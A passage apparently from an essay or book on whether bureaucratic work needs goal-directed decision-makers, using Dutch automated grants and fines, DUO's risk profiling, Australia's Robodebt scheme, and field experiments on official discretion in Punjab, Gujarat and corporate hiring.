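They distinguish three stages. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, officials deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, people still handle the files, but their software leaves them little to decide. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, computers process routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff design the systems, manage the process, or deal with questions and objections.

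Bovens and Zouridis argue, following earlier German work, that if-then rules are much easier to automate than rules that set goals. A programmer can translate "if the speed is this much over the limit, the fine is that much", but a law that only lists the interests an official has to weigh gives the programmer very little to translate. Automation is also easier in large, centralised offices where many people do similar work, and where lawyers and system designers have the support of managers who care about efficiency. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way.

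The type of rule affects whether work gets automated, but automation also partly determines the type of rule. Bovens and Zouridis note that once an office has computers, the pressure to formalise the law increases. Student grants began under something close to a goal rule (help gifted people who can't pay) and ended under a long list of if-then rules. So a computer's ability to apply today's rules doesn't show that the work was always rote.

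For traffic fines, a committee advises on which offences belong in the automated system. According to de Wilde and Nauta, its policy is that an offence should be morally neutral, objectively verifiable, and free of injury or damage. Better machines can verify more offences without an officer present. According to Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025*, new cameras detected over 73,000 of that year's 248,020 offences of holding a phone or similar device in traffic. These cameras need better image recognition than speed cameras, but they don't need to be any more goal-directed.

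### Whether the computer did the same job

Hundreds of case manager positions disappeared, and the offices kept issuing grants and fines. This fits the availability explanation well, since the state stopped employing people for the work once computers could process the files.

The decisions may even have improved. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on similar agencies, which found that decisions followed the law much more closely when a program supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the program covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on the program too heavily for the rest.

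But this measures quality against the rules, and the rules had changed. Grant officers used to decide whether a particular student needed and deserved help, while the computer checked whether the entries on a form met certain conditions. A logarithm is the same number whoever calculates it, but a student whose father kept bad accounts for his shop might get a different grant from the computer than from an official who had tried to estimate what the shop really earned. The computer didn't do the officials' old job, so its success can't show that the old job needed no goals.

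The old job may not have been worth keeping. Officials used some of their discretion to penalise girls and car owners, and fixed rules may well have served poor students better. Finding out would require comparing how many able students from poor families reached university under each system with similar funding, and Bovens and Zouridis make no such comparison.

The figures for the fines are better, but they have the same weakness. De Wilde and Nauta conclude that the 1990 law has largely achieved what its makers wanted. It relieved the police, prosecutors and courts of much work, and the state now collects 93 per cent of the fines. These aims concern administrative efficiency. Many of the traffic rules exist to make roads safer, but the government's explanatory memorandum for the law did not mention road safety.

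Someone who holds the necessity explanation would have expected all this, because these offices had spent decades making the work rote.

### The cases that still go to people

In 2023 people appealed to a prosecutor against just over 6 per cent of traffic fines, and a third of those appeals got the decision annulled. At nearly 8 million fines a year, that would mean roughly 480,000 appeals and 160,000 annulments. De Wilde and Nauta show that prosecutors and judges can lower a fine because of the circumstances of the offence or the person, and that the government said so when it proposed the law. Bovens and Zouridis were therefore mistaken when they wrote that a prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine even if a traffic sign had been missing.

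Cameras can easily triple the number of fines, but each appeal hearing still takes up someone's time, and finding enough people is difficult. The prosecution office that handles these appeals must offer a hearing, but for years it often failed to. In August 2022 it stopped holding hearings altogether, even for people who asked for one. An appeal court rejected lack of staff as an excuse and began cutting fines by a quarter for people without professional representation. Hearings resumed in October 2023, after the office had hired more staff.

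De Wilde and Nauta also describe the harm an if-then rule can do when nobody checks the results. The Dutch vehicle authority compares its registers every day to find uninsured vehicles. Some owners who had scrapped a car, or had a moped in pieces in a shed, had not told the authority and got a new fine every three months. Surcharges accumulated, and some owners were detained for not paying. The procedure had worked as written, but it was punishing people for not insuring vehicles that could not be driven.

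The authority now fines such owners at most twice a year. It sends warnings first, and its staff contact people who have had several fines in a row. Officials from five agencies also meet to discuss what each of them can do about the worst cases. This is much closer to what the old grant officers did than to processing forms.

Something similar is happening with the surcharges, which CJIB has been able to waive since June 2025 where they cause disproportionate hardship. It had received about 760 requests by the end of February 2026, according to *Rechtsstaat en Rechtsorde* (2026), a letter to parliament from the justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid). When the ministry wrote, CJIB had granted nearly 390 and refused about 160. These are very few compared with 8 million fines, and in *Verkeersboetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026) CJIB asked for a change in the law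 to adjust the surcharges themselves. The computer could only apply the percentage it was given, but people at the agency could see how that percentage affected debtors and ask for a different one.

Other Dutch agencies divide the work in much the same way. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in 2014 a computer made 77 per cent of decisions on child benefit applications, and that computers decide about 90 per cent of 11 million yearly tax returns. Officials handle the rest, including cases of suspected fraud, cases involving a foreign country whose records the computer can't consult, and cases that raise points of law too complicated or expensive to turn into code.

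Before offices used language models, their programs lacked both goals and general competence. We therefore can't tell from the programs' failure on hard cases whether such cases need someone with a goal or only general competence.

### When a program only assists an official

In the 2002 account, discretion moves from officials to designers as computers advance. Zouridis and colleagues, two of whom wrote that account, largely stand by it in their 2020 review. They also report an objection from Frans Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, who found in 2007 that officials in automated offices still had room for interpretation, which the computer merely hid. Someone who enters the facts of a case can often choose how to describe them, and the description may determine the result.

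A 2018 survey gives some idea of how officials experience this. In *Automation and discretion* (2021), de Boer and Raaphorst questioned inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, who visit places like slaughterhouses and restaurants. Some used a new system called INSPECT, which produced a verdict from the observations they entered. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

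Of the 549 inspectors in the final sample, 82 used INSPECT. They felt slightly less free than the others, but the correlation was only −0.11, so using the system accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in how free inspectors felt. Once the study adjusted for how strictly inspectors believed in obeying rules, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). Users were slightly more inclined to apply the rules strictly. De Boer and Raaphorst had also expected users to explain less and to pay less attention to the views of colleagues and others. They found no difference in how much users explained, and if anything users paid more attention to other people's views.

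The survey compared people who already used the system with people who didn't, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. The minister stopped INSPECT's development in 2019 because of its cost and poor project management. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a program that issues verdicts has taken over the judgement, since an inspector still has to go into a kitchen and decide what to record.

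### The discretion of the designers

Laws contain vague terms that a program can't run on, so somebody has to decide what counts as income, or which journeys qualify for travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the designers who make these choices are the successors of the old case managers, although they never see a case. An administrative court later rejected the way the designers of the student grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. When a designer misreads a rule, the system gets every file of that kind wrong, rather than only some of them, as when an officer misreads it. This happened on a very large scale with Australia's automated welfare debts, known as Robodebt.

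Zouridis and colleagues think that the designers' discretion has grown since 2000. CJIB keeps a small group of software developers in a separate building nearby and leaves them free to think up improvements. Managers have the final say, but the developers largely steer what gets built. The systems for child benefit and income tax had become so old and patched that even computer specialists could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. Some of those systems also could not delete a wrong entry, so staff could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

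Politicians also have discretion of this kind, because they set the amounts. De Wilde and Nauta calculate that traffic fines have risen by more than 220 per cent since 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 70 per cent. Some of the increases were meant to fill budget gaps. Because the amounts come from a fixed list and collection is automatic, one decision in The Hague changes millions of fines.

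Bovens and Zouridis saw one clear benefit in automation: an official's personal prejudices could no longer affect a grant. An official could no longer, for example, look out of the window to see which applicants had come by car. Later events in student finance make this benefit doubtful. DUO, the agency that now pays the grants, gives students who live away from their parents about €200 a month more (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Some students claim the extra money while living at home, and a form can't establish where a student actually lives.

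From 2012 DUO used a program to score students for their risk of cheating. The score was higher for younger students, those in vocational education and those living close to their parents, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. According to a ministry letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, DUO's staff, rather than the program, then chose whom to investigate, a contractor visited the addresses, and DUO judged the contractor's reports. The agency selected about 21,500 students in this way between 2013 and 2022.

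The Dutch data protection authority found that the three risk factors rested on "experience and common sense", with no objective justification. The government told the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2024) that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak. The risk factors came from the same sort of reasoning as the old belief about girls and sewing, but a program applied them to every student with this grant for about ten years.

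DUO's staff may have added to the discrimination. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports official statistics showing that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when the risk was low. The score alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The rest most likely arose when people picked names from the list, in which case the selection reflected the prejudices of DUO's officials as well as those of the designers.

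DUO stopped using the risk profile in June 2023, after journalists had reported how often its investigators targeted students with a migration background. According to the education ministry's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a court later ruled in one case that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. The government has set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, according to the magazine LINDA. The program could not have detected the problem, because it had no data on descent and no purpose to check its results against. DUO's staff did have such a purpose, but outsiders still had to make the agency stop.

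## Australia's automated welfare debts, known as Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid out welfare benefits, claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people using a calculation that the law did not allow. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, automated the department's debt claims without a change in the law, whereas the Netherlands changed its law on student grants so that a computer could apply it. Some commentators concluded from Robodebt that an official should have looked at each case.

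### How officials checked a mismatch

People on benefits reported their earnings to the department each fortnight, and employers reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office. The department had compared the two for years, but a mismatch alone proved nothing, because someone might have earned all of the year's money before losing her job and claiming benefits.

So a compliance officer read the file for an explanation and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department claimed debts only after these checks. Officers got through about 20,000 files a year, starting with those most likely to involve large overpayments. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, described this process in its 2023 report, whose overview makes up most of barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal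 Commission Findings* (2023).

Most mismatches therefore went unexamined. According to an internal email from November 2014, quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department had 260,000 mismatches for a single tax year and enough staff to examine about 30,000. Officials counted 866,857 unexamined cases from three tax years, which would have taken about 29 years to clear at 30,000 a year.

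The department thought this backlog was worth more than a billion dollars. The Royal Commission doubted it, because a mismatch does not always mean an overpayment and officers had probably already found most of the money.

Under the new process, a computer sent out letters asking people to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure. If they confirmed it, didn't answer, or couldn't explain the difference, the program spread that figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result. People who truthfully confirmed their yearly earnings had no warning that the program would use their answer this way.

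### Averaging $26,000 over a year

Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the tax year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Then she finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all. The real benefit rules were more complicated, but say the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. She had no income while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full $500 each fortnight and owes nothing.

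The program divides $26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigns $1,000 to each. An income of $1,000 would have reduced her benefit by

0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450,

leaving $50. The program concludes that she received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work:

13 × 450 = $5,850.

The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,435.

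If her employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the program would have spread the money over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to state the tax year.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also miss a real overpayment. Under the same invented rules, a man who earns an undeclared $200 only every second fortnight averages $100, so the program would miss the $50 he owes for each fortnight he worked. But the errors did not cancel out. The department's own analysis in December 2014 found that averaging increased debts by 13 per cent.

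Irregular earnings were common among the people the scheme targeted. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, notes that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours and students' academic year doesn't match the tax year. The law used actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they needed it.

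### The burden of proof

To clear herself, the woman in the example would have had to find her old payslips. The department told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but in its letters it asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department had left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online, and many letters went to old addresses.

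In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online version of the scheme, had debts based on averaging.

The department had left its officers' investigations to recipients instead of automating them. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* is a news report on a 2017 inquiry by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments. It attributes the main efficiency to making individuals supply the information, so that the department no longer had to ask employers.

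The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that about 20 per cent of cases ended with no debt after the person sent more information, a rate the Ombudsman's inquiry found consistent with the old manual process. The similar rates don't show that the debts were equally accurate. Under the old process, an officer could get evidence from an employer without the recipient's help. Under the new one, somebody who never saw the letter could owe nothing and still be counted among the 80 per cent recorded as having a debt.

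### How the scheme survived its critics

Officials at the Department of Social Services, a separate department in charge of benefit policy, objected before the scheme began. In November 2014 one of them wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that nobody could defend such debts in court. The department's lawyers reached a similar but more cautious view in December. In February 2015 a paper for ministers said the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March said no change was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

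The Royal Commission found "a powerful drive for savings" behind the scheme. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The commission concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why the need for a new law had disappeared within weeks.

From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at that point. The government continued it, and according to a footnote in the Australian Government's response to the commission, most of the people targeted were targeted after early 2017.

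The usual checks failed to stop the scheme. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules matched the law, but the Department of Social Services had misled his office about the department's own earlier advice. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging income could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but nobody asked for a final version.

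Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. The government's lawyers told the department that income averaging could not prove Masterton's debt. The department then set out to recalculate her debt to zero rather than defend the method in court. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November, and the court declared in Amato's case that such debts had no valid basis.

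### Refunds, settlements and findings of corruption

Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 people. It has since promised to refund what people paid and cancel the remaining debts.

In addition to the refunds, a first class-action settlement in 2021 paid about $112 million in compensation. The judge was not convinced at the time that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) quotes him as saying that, when in doubt between a conspiracy and a stuff-up, "one should usually choose a stuff-up".

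The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Using these, the lawyers added a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The claim never went to trial, but in June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

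The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct, but judged there was not enough admissible evidence to prosecute. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

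### Would an official have caught the errors?

Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022) write in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* that the department raised these debts "with no human oversight". A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took the Royal Commission's main message to be that "There should have been a human in the loop". If that diagnosis is right, Robodebt looks like good evidence for the necessity explanation. The department replaced officers who were trying to find out what somebody had earned with a program that wasn't trying to find out anything, and the results were terrible.

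This argument has some merit. The old officers would probably have cleared the woman in the example with one call to her employer. They might also have caught errors unrelated to averaging. For example, the online system sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same wages twice, which a person reading the file could well have noticed.

But the department had already tried averaging with staff handling the cases, before it introduced the online system. This manual version ran from July 2015 to July 2016, according to the dates in an information request on the website Right to Know. When a recipient didn't reply, the department still based the debt on the tax office's figures. One of the officers, Colleen Taylor, saw the problem. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in early 2016 she wrote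 to her supervisor and an internal help desk about debts based on averaged income. The online system still went ahead that July.

Staff had little power to correct the online system either. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. Much like the New York adders with their coloured pencils, an officer under such orders has to pass on an answer that she may well know is wrong.

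If the department had kept the computer but required evidence of actual fortnightly income before claiming a debt, the woman in the example would have owed nothing, even if she never opened the letter and no official saw her file. If it had instead kept averaging and hired an official to approve each debt, without letting them look any further, she would have got the same bill for $5,850. An official with the power to demand pay records and overrule the average could have prevented the bill, but the department would then have been back to its old process and its limit of 20,000 or 30,000 files a year.

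The faulty averaging rule did more of the damage than the absence of officials, though the two are hard to separate. The expected savings depended on doing without officers, and without officers or employers' records the department had only annual income totals. Averaging turned those totals into fortnightly figures at almost no cost. The computer mostly added scale, by letting a few designers and managers apply one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people.

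Robodebt also had plenty of people pursuing goals. According to the Royal Commission, those in charge measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. When the plan conflicted with the law, officials wrote a proposal that didn't mention the conflict, and when the Ombudsman asked about it, they gave him a false explanation. They chose and revised their steps to achieve a goal, as goal-directed components do, but their goal was savings rather than correct benefits.

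The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are more consistent with this reading than with the lawyer's slogan. In the two that deal specifically with automated decisions, the commission called for a clear way to appeal, plain explanations, published rules and a body to audit the systems, but not for an official to look at every decision. In others, it called for the agency to consult its frontline staff when it designs a new program and to respond to what they report.

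Robodebt provides little evidence about whether the officers' work needed someone with a goal. Calculating a debt from fortnightly pay is routine, but finding out what somebody earned three years ago, from an employer that may have closed, is partly open-ended. When the department stopped finding this out, recipients had to do it themselves, and if they didn't, usually nobody did. The necessity explanation predicts that goal-seeking will turn up elsewhere in this way, but so does the availability explanation, because the program could only match records and do arithmetic. It had no goal of establishing past earnings, and it also couldn't question an employer and understand the reply.

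## Experiments that gave officials more or less freedom to decide

Offices where people do all the work are a better test than Robodebt if officials' discretion varies, because tight rules limit what officials can decide without making them less intelligent. If the work benefits from someone pursuing its purpose, it should suffer when the rules prevent officials from doing so. Otherwise, tight rules should do little harm, and they may help by keeping officials' private aims out of their decisions.

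The objection that institutions had no alternative to people only partly applies to this evidence, because institutions could still choose how much to let those people decide, and their choices varied widely. But these choices were seldom random. If a ministry gives its best staff the most freedom, freedom will look good whatever its real effect. In Pakistan and India, governments let economists change officials' discretion in randomly chosen cases. A third study, of hiring in private firms, isn't an experiment, but it covers tens of thousands of decisions in which managers could follow a test score or overrule it.

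### Office supplies in Punjab

Each government office in the Pakistani province of Punjab has one officer who buys what the others need. If a teacher asks for pens, the officer collects quotes (usually three) and takes the cheapest. After delivery the officer sends the paperwork to the local branch of the Accountant General, a federal agency, which checks it before releasing the money. The staff there can ask for more documents and hold the payment until they are satisfied. Vendors who expect to wait for months are likely to charge more.

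Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, randomly assigned about 600 of these officers to four groups. The first group got more autonomy. Each officer received 100,000 rupees (about 1,000 dollars, or a tenth of an average budget) to spend without prior approval, although auditors could still examine the spending after the year ended. For all other purchases, the finance department issued a list of the documents monitors could demand. Officers in the second group could earn bonuses. A committee ranked them on value for money, and over the year the best 7.5 per cent earned two months' extra salary, the next 22.5 per cent one month's and the next 45 per cent half a month's. The third group got both autonomy and bonuses, and the fourth got neither.

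The economists compared more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, and adjusted for the exact variety of each good. Autonomy lowered prices by 8 to 9 per cent without changing what the offices bought or how much. Prices were 3 per cent lower with bonuses alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Autonomy saved enough money in this fairly small group of offices to run five schools.

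The effects differed greatly between districts. Government budgets in Punjab lapse at the end of June, so a slow monitor approves many purchases that month. Autonomy made no difference to prices where monitors had left fewer than 22 per cent of approvals until June, but where they had left more, it lowered prices by up to 20 per cent according to the paper's introduction and up to 15 per cent according to its conclusion. Bonuses showed the opposite pattern, lowering prices by 6 per cent under quick monitors and having no effect once monitors left 48 per cent of approvals until June, presumably because an officer can't do much about the price when somebody else is holding up the payment.

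Bandiera and colleagues explain this with a small model in which officers and monitors may each be good or bad, a bad one being either corrupt or lazy. In their illustration, the lowest possible price is 100. Left alone, a good officer pays 100 and a bad one 123. A good monitor gets the bad officer down to 113 and leaves the good officer at 100. A bad monitor pushes the good officer up to 135 and the bad one up to 138. If half of the officers and half of the monitors are bad, the average price with monitoring is

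(100 + 113 + 135 + 138) ÷ 4 = 121.5.

Without monitors, the average is (100 + 123) ÷ 2 = 111.5, which is 8 per cent lower than with them. But if every monitor were good, the average with monitoring would be 106.5, and removing the monitors would raise it by about 5 per cent. So whether giving officials discretion helps depends on how good the monitors are who would otherwise have it.

The split by monitor is less secure than the average effect, because Bandiera and colleagues thought of it only after the experiment began, while talking to the officers. They also kept the same officers throughout, whereas a permanent change might attract people who wanted the job for the unsupervised cash.

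Faster payment can't account for the whole saving. Even if cash had spared every vendor a six-month wait, this would explain the fall in prices only if vendors had been charging interest of 242 per cent a year. Officers with autonomy also spent 16 per cent more time on procurement and became less interested in vendors who could give them credit or help them get approvals. If anything, the highest prices fell too, which suggests that officers didn't abuse their freedom by paying exorbitant prices.

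This experiment's evidence about goals is less clear than its headline result because it combined two changes. The officers gained discretion, and a list of permitted documents replaced some of the monitors' discretion. That list is close to an if-then rule to pay if the papers on it are in order. Prices may have fallen because the officers had more freedom, because the monitors had less, or both.

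### Choosing which factories to inspect in Gujarat

The Pollution Control Board of Gujarat, a state in western India, can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. It has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require, so its officials choose where to go. In one case, inspectors visited a plant in September 2008, and the board ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment about two weeks later. Inspectors came back twice, and in May the board ordered the plant to close again. The plant changed its production process, and in June the board let it reopen.

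For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues arranged extra inspections for half of a group of 960 plants. The board could not choose where the extra inspectors went. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials, each plant in that half was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants had been assigned extra inspections.

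The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants became only slightly cleaner. According to the article's supplement, about 60 per cent of pollution readings met the legal limit at plants that got neither the extra inspections nor a reminder letter. Extra inspections without a letter raised that share by roughly 2.5 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

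Duflo and colleagues think that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. This matters because the board usually took no action. At any given point in a case, it left the plant alone about 83 per cent of the time. By the supplement's estimates, it did so about 70 per cent of the time even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit. Finding a moderate violation therefore usually achieves nothing, and most of the value of inspecting comes from reaching the few plants that the board might act against.

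When officials could choose which plants to inspect, they concentrated heavily on the ones they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants could get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the board's behaviour, fitted it to data from the experiment and simulated other ways of choosing plants. In the simulations, the inspections the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

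The factor of three comes from the model, and nobody has measured it directly. About 18 per cent of plants also dropped out before the final survey, mostly because they had closed, though closures were about as common in both groups. A bigger limitation is that random choice is a very weak comparison, because it uses no information about a plant's industry, size or last ten readings. Any method that used some of this information would probably do better, with or without an official.

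In the model, the board assigns inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible, given an imperfect signal of how dirty each plant is. A computer with the same signal could make the same assignments. Duflo and colleagues also found that the board's information was poor. Officials may know things that aren't recorded on any computer, such as which plant the neighbours complain about, but the study doesn't show how much of their advantage came from such knowledge.

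The officials also kept most of their discretion during the experiment. They still chose their usual inspections and decided whom to punish, which is probably the more open-ended part of the job.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined fifteen firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. In these firms, the alternative to discretion was much better than a lottery. Turnover was very high. Half of those who left had stayed no more than 99 days, and they spent the first weeks in paid training.

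The firms bought a test from an outside company, which had looked for the questions whose answers best predicted how workers later performed. Applicants answered questions about their computer skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. A formula then rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour and could hire whomever they liked.

Different sites introduced the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. This shows that the colours contained useful information and that managers made some use of it, but not whether they should have relied on it more.

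Hoffman and colleagues counted how often each manager passed over a better-rated applicant for a worse-rated one. Suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow over the two rejected greens counts as two exceptions. The maximum is six, if the manager hires both yellows and rejects all three greens, so the exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent. Among 445 managers who made 91,000 hires, the average rate was 22 per cent.

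Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that they did not overrule it only when they knew better. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with stays about 6 per cent shorter, even among managers at the same site with similar applicants. The test also helped less at sites where managers often overruled it. It lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at a site with an average exception rate, and by about 9 per cent at a site one standard deviation above average.

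A manager who made many exceptions might have had unusually weak greens to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for reds stayed 14 per cent longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4 per cent longer, a difference that could be chance. Managers also do not seem to have given up longer stays in return for faster workers. In the six firms that measured output per hour, hires by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.

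The main weakness is that the records show hires but not offers. If a green applicant turned down a job and a yellow one took it, the manager appears to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error should be less common. But managers also differed in ways that nobody controlled, and no firm in the study hired on test results alone. The evidence favours giving managers less discretion, but it doesn't show how well the test would work without their judgment.

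### Working to rule

Workers sometimes protest by giving up their own discretion. In a work-to-rule, they obey every regulation to the letter and do nothing outside their job descriptions. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers in a dispute with the city would sometimes follow every rule in the traffic code, which brought the centre of Paris to a standstill.

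If such stories are typical, rulebooks describe much less of a job than their writers think, and organisations depend on staff who know when to ignore them. This would support the first argument for the necessity explanation, that instructions never cover everything. But the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The effect of working strictly to the rules would also be hard to measure, because protesters often refuse overtime at the same time, which also lowers output.

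These protests are also a flawed trial of work without goals, because the drivers had the goal of winning the dispute and read the rules in whatever way caused the most delay. A machine that followed the same code might cause trouble too, but not on purpose. The New York adders also did only what the rules demanded, without harming their tables, but their rules covered nearly the whole job and they weren't protesting.

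### When discretion helped

Discretion worked better than a slow monitor in Punjab and a lottery in Gujarat, but worse than a statistical score in the hiring firms. Only the score had been built from past results to predict something the organisation wanted. This is roughly what the availability explanation predicts. People's judgement looked valuable where the alternative used no information or obstructed the work, and much less valuable where there was a reasonably competent substitute. But three studies in different countries and kinds of work can't establish a rule, and the competent substitute appeared in the simplest job.

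Local information wasn't enough to ensure good decisions. Officials in Gujarat knew too little about pollution and still did far better than chance. The hiring managers had interviews and CVs, which the test didn't use, and many of them seem to have made worse decisions because of them.

One likely reason is that the managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. The test company could match thousands of applicants' answers with what happened afterwards because the jobs were nearly identical and the result was easy to count. Judgement may be worth more where jobs are more complex. Hoffman and colleagues mention research on scientific grants in which expert reviewers picked up information about the quality of proposals that CVs and other measurements didn't capture.

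Repeated decisions make a score possible, but someone still has to build it. The purchases in Punjab were at least as repetitive as the hiring, and the officers with more freedom did well without a score to follow. One could have been built from the estimates Bandiera and colleagues made of what each item ought to cost given its attributes, which they used to compare prices. A rule that buyers must not exceed that estimate might have saved as much as autonomy did, but it might also have left schools without pens whenever the market price rose. The experiment didn't test such a rule, so it can't show whether officers with freedom would have done better.

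In all three settings, the decider's own aims mattered or could have. Kang and Silveira's *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, a study of how California enforces the US Clean Water Act, describes the usual trade-off, in which a regulator with discretion can use expertise to direct enforcement where it does the most good, but may also serve private interests because of "capture, corruption, or lack of dedication". Economists who write about delegation have long made the same point about firms. The results from Punjab also show that a rule meant to restrain one official's aims often works by giving power to another official with aims of their own. A fixed score avoids this in individual cases, but its designers may still build their prejudices into it, as the risk profile for Dutch students showed.

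### What an official loses along with discretion

When an office takes away an official's discretion, it stops her from pursuing the purpose of the work in her own way and from using what she knows. A buyer in Punjab may know a cheaper shop across town that won't wait six months to be paid. If she has to buy from a more expensive one, the office loses the benefit of that knowledge, and perhaps of some good reasoning about prices. A gain from discretion could therefore come entirely from knowledge and intelligence, so it doesn't by itself show that the work needs someone who wants a particular result.

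The bonuses in Punjab come closer to separating the two. They gave an officer a stronger reason to get a low price without changing her knowledge or powers. Prices fell where the monitor was quick, so how hard a person pursues the goal does seem to matter. But by Bandiera and colleagues' rough calculation, 72 per cent of that fall came from the extra time officers spent on procurement, which a search program would have put in without a bonus. The other 28 per cent might reflect shrewder pursuit of the goal, such as harder bargaining, or error in the estimate.

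The hiring study has the same difficulty in reverse, because the damage from overruling the test could have come from the managers' goals or from their lack of competence. Hoffman and colleagues can't tell whether these managers wanted something other than good workers, such as people with similar interests to their own, or wanted good workers and were bad at recognising them.

A cleaner experiment would use people who know every shop in the district and reason well about prices. Some would decide for themselves what to do next and make the purchases, while the rest would only answer questions from an official who did the buying. If prices were the same in both groups, the officers' freedom to pursue a goal probably contributed little to the gain from autonomy in Punjab.

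## Complex work split among people who see only a small piece

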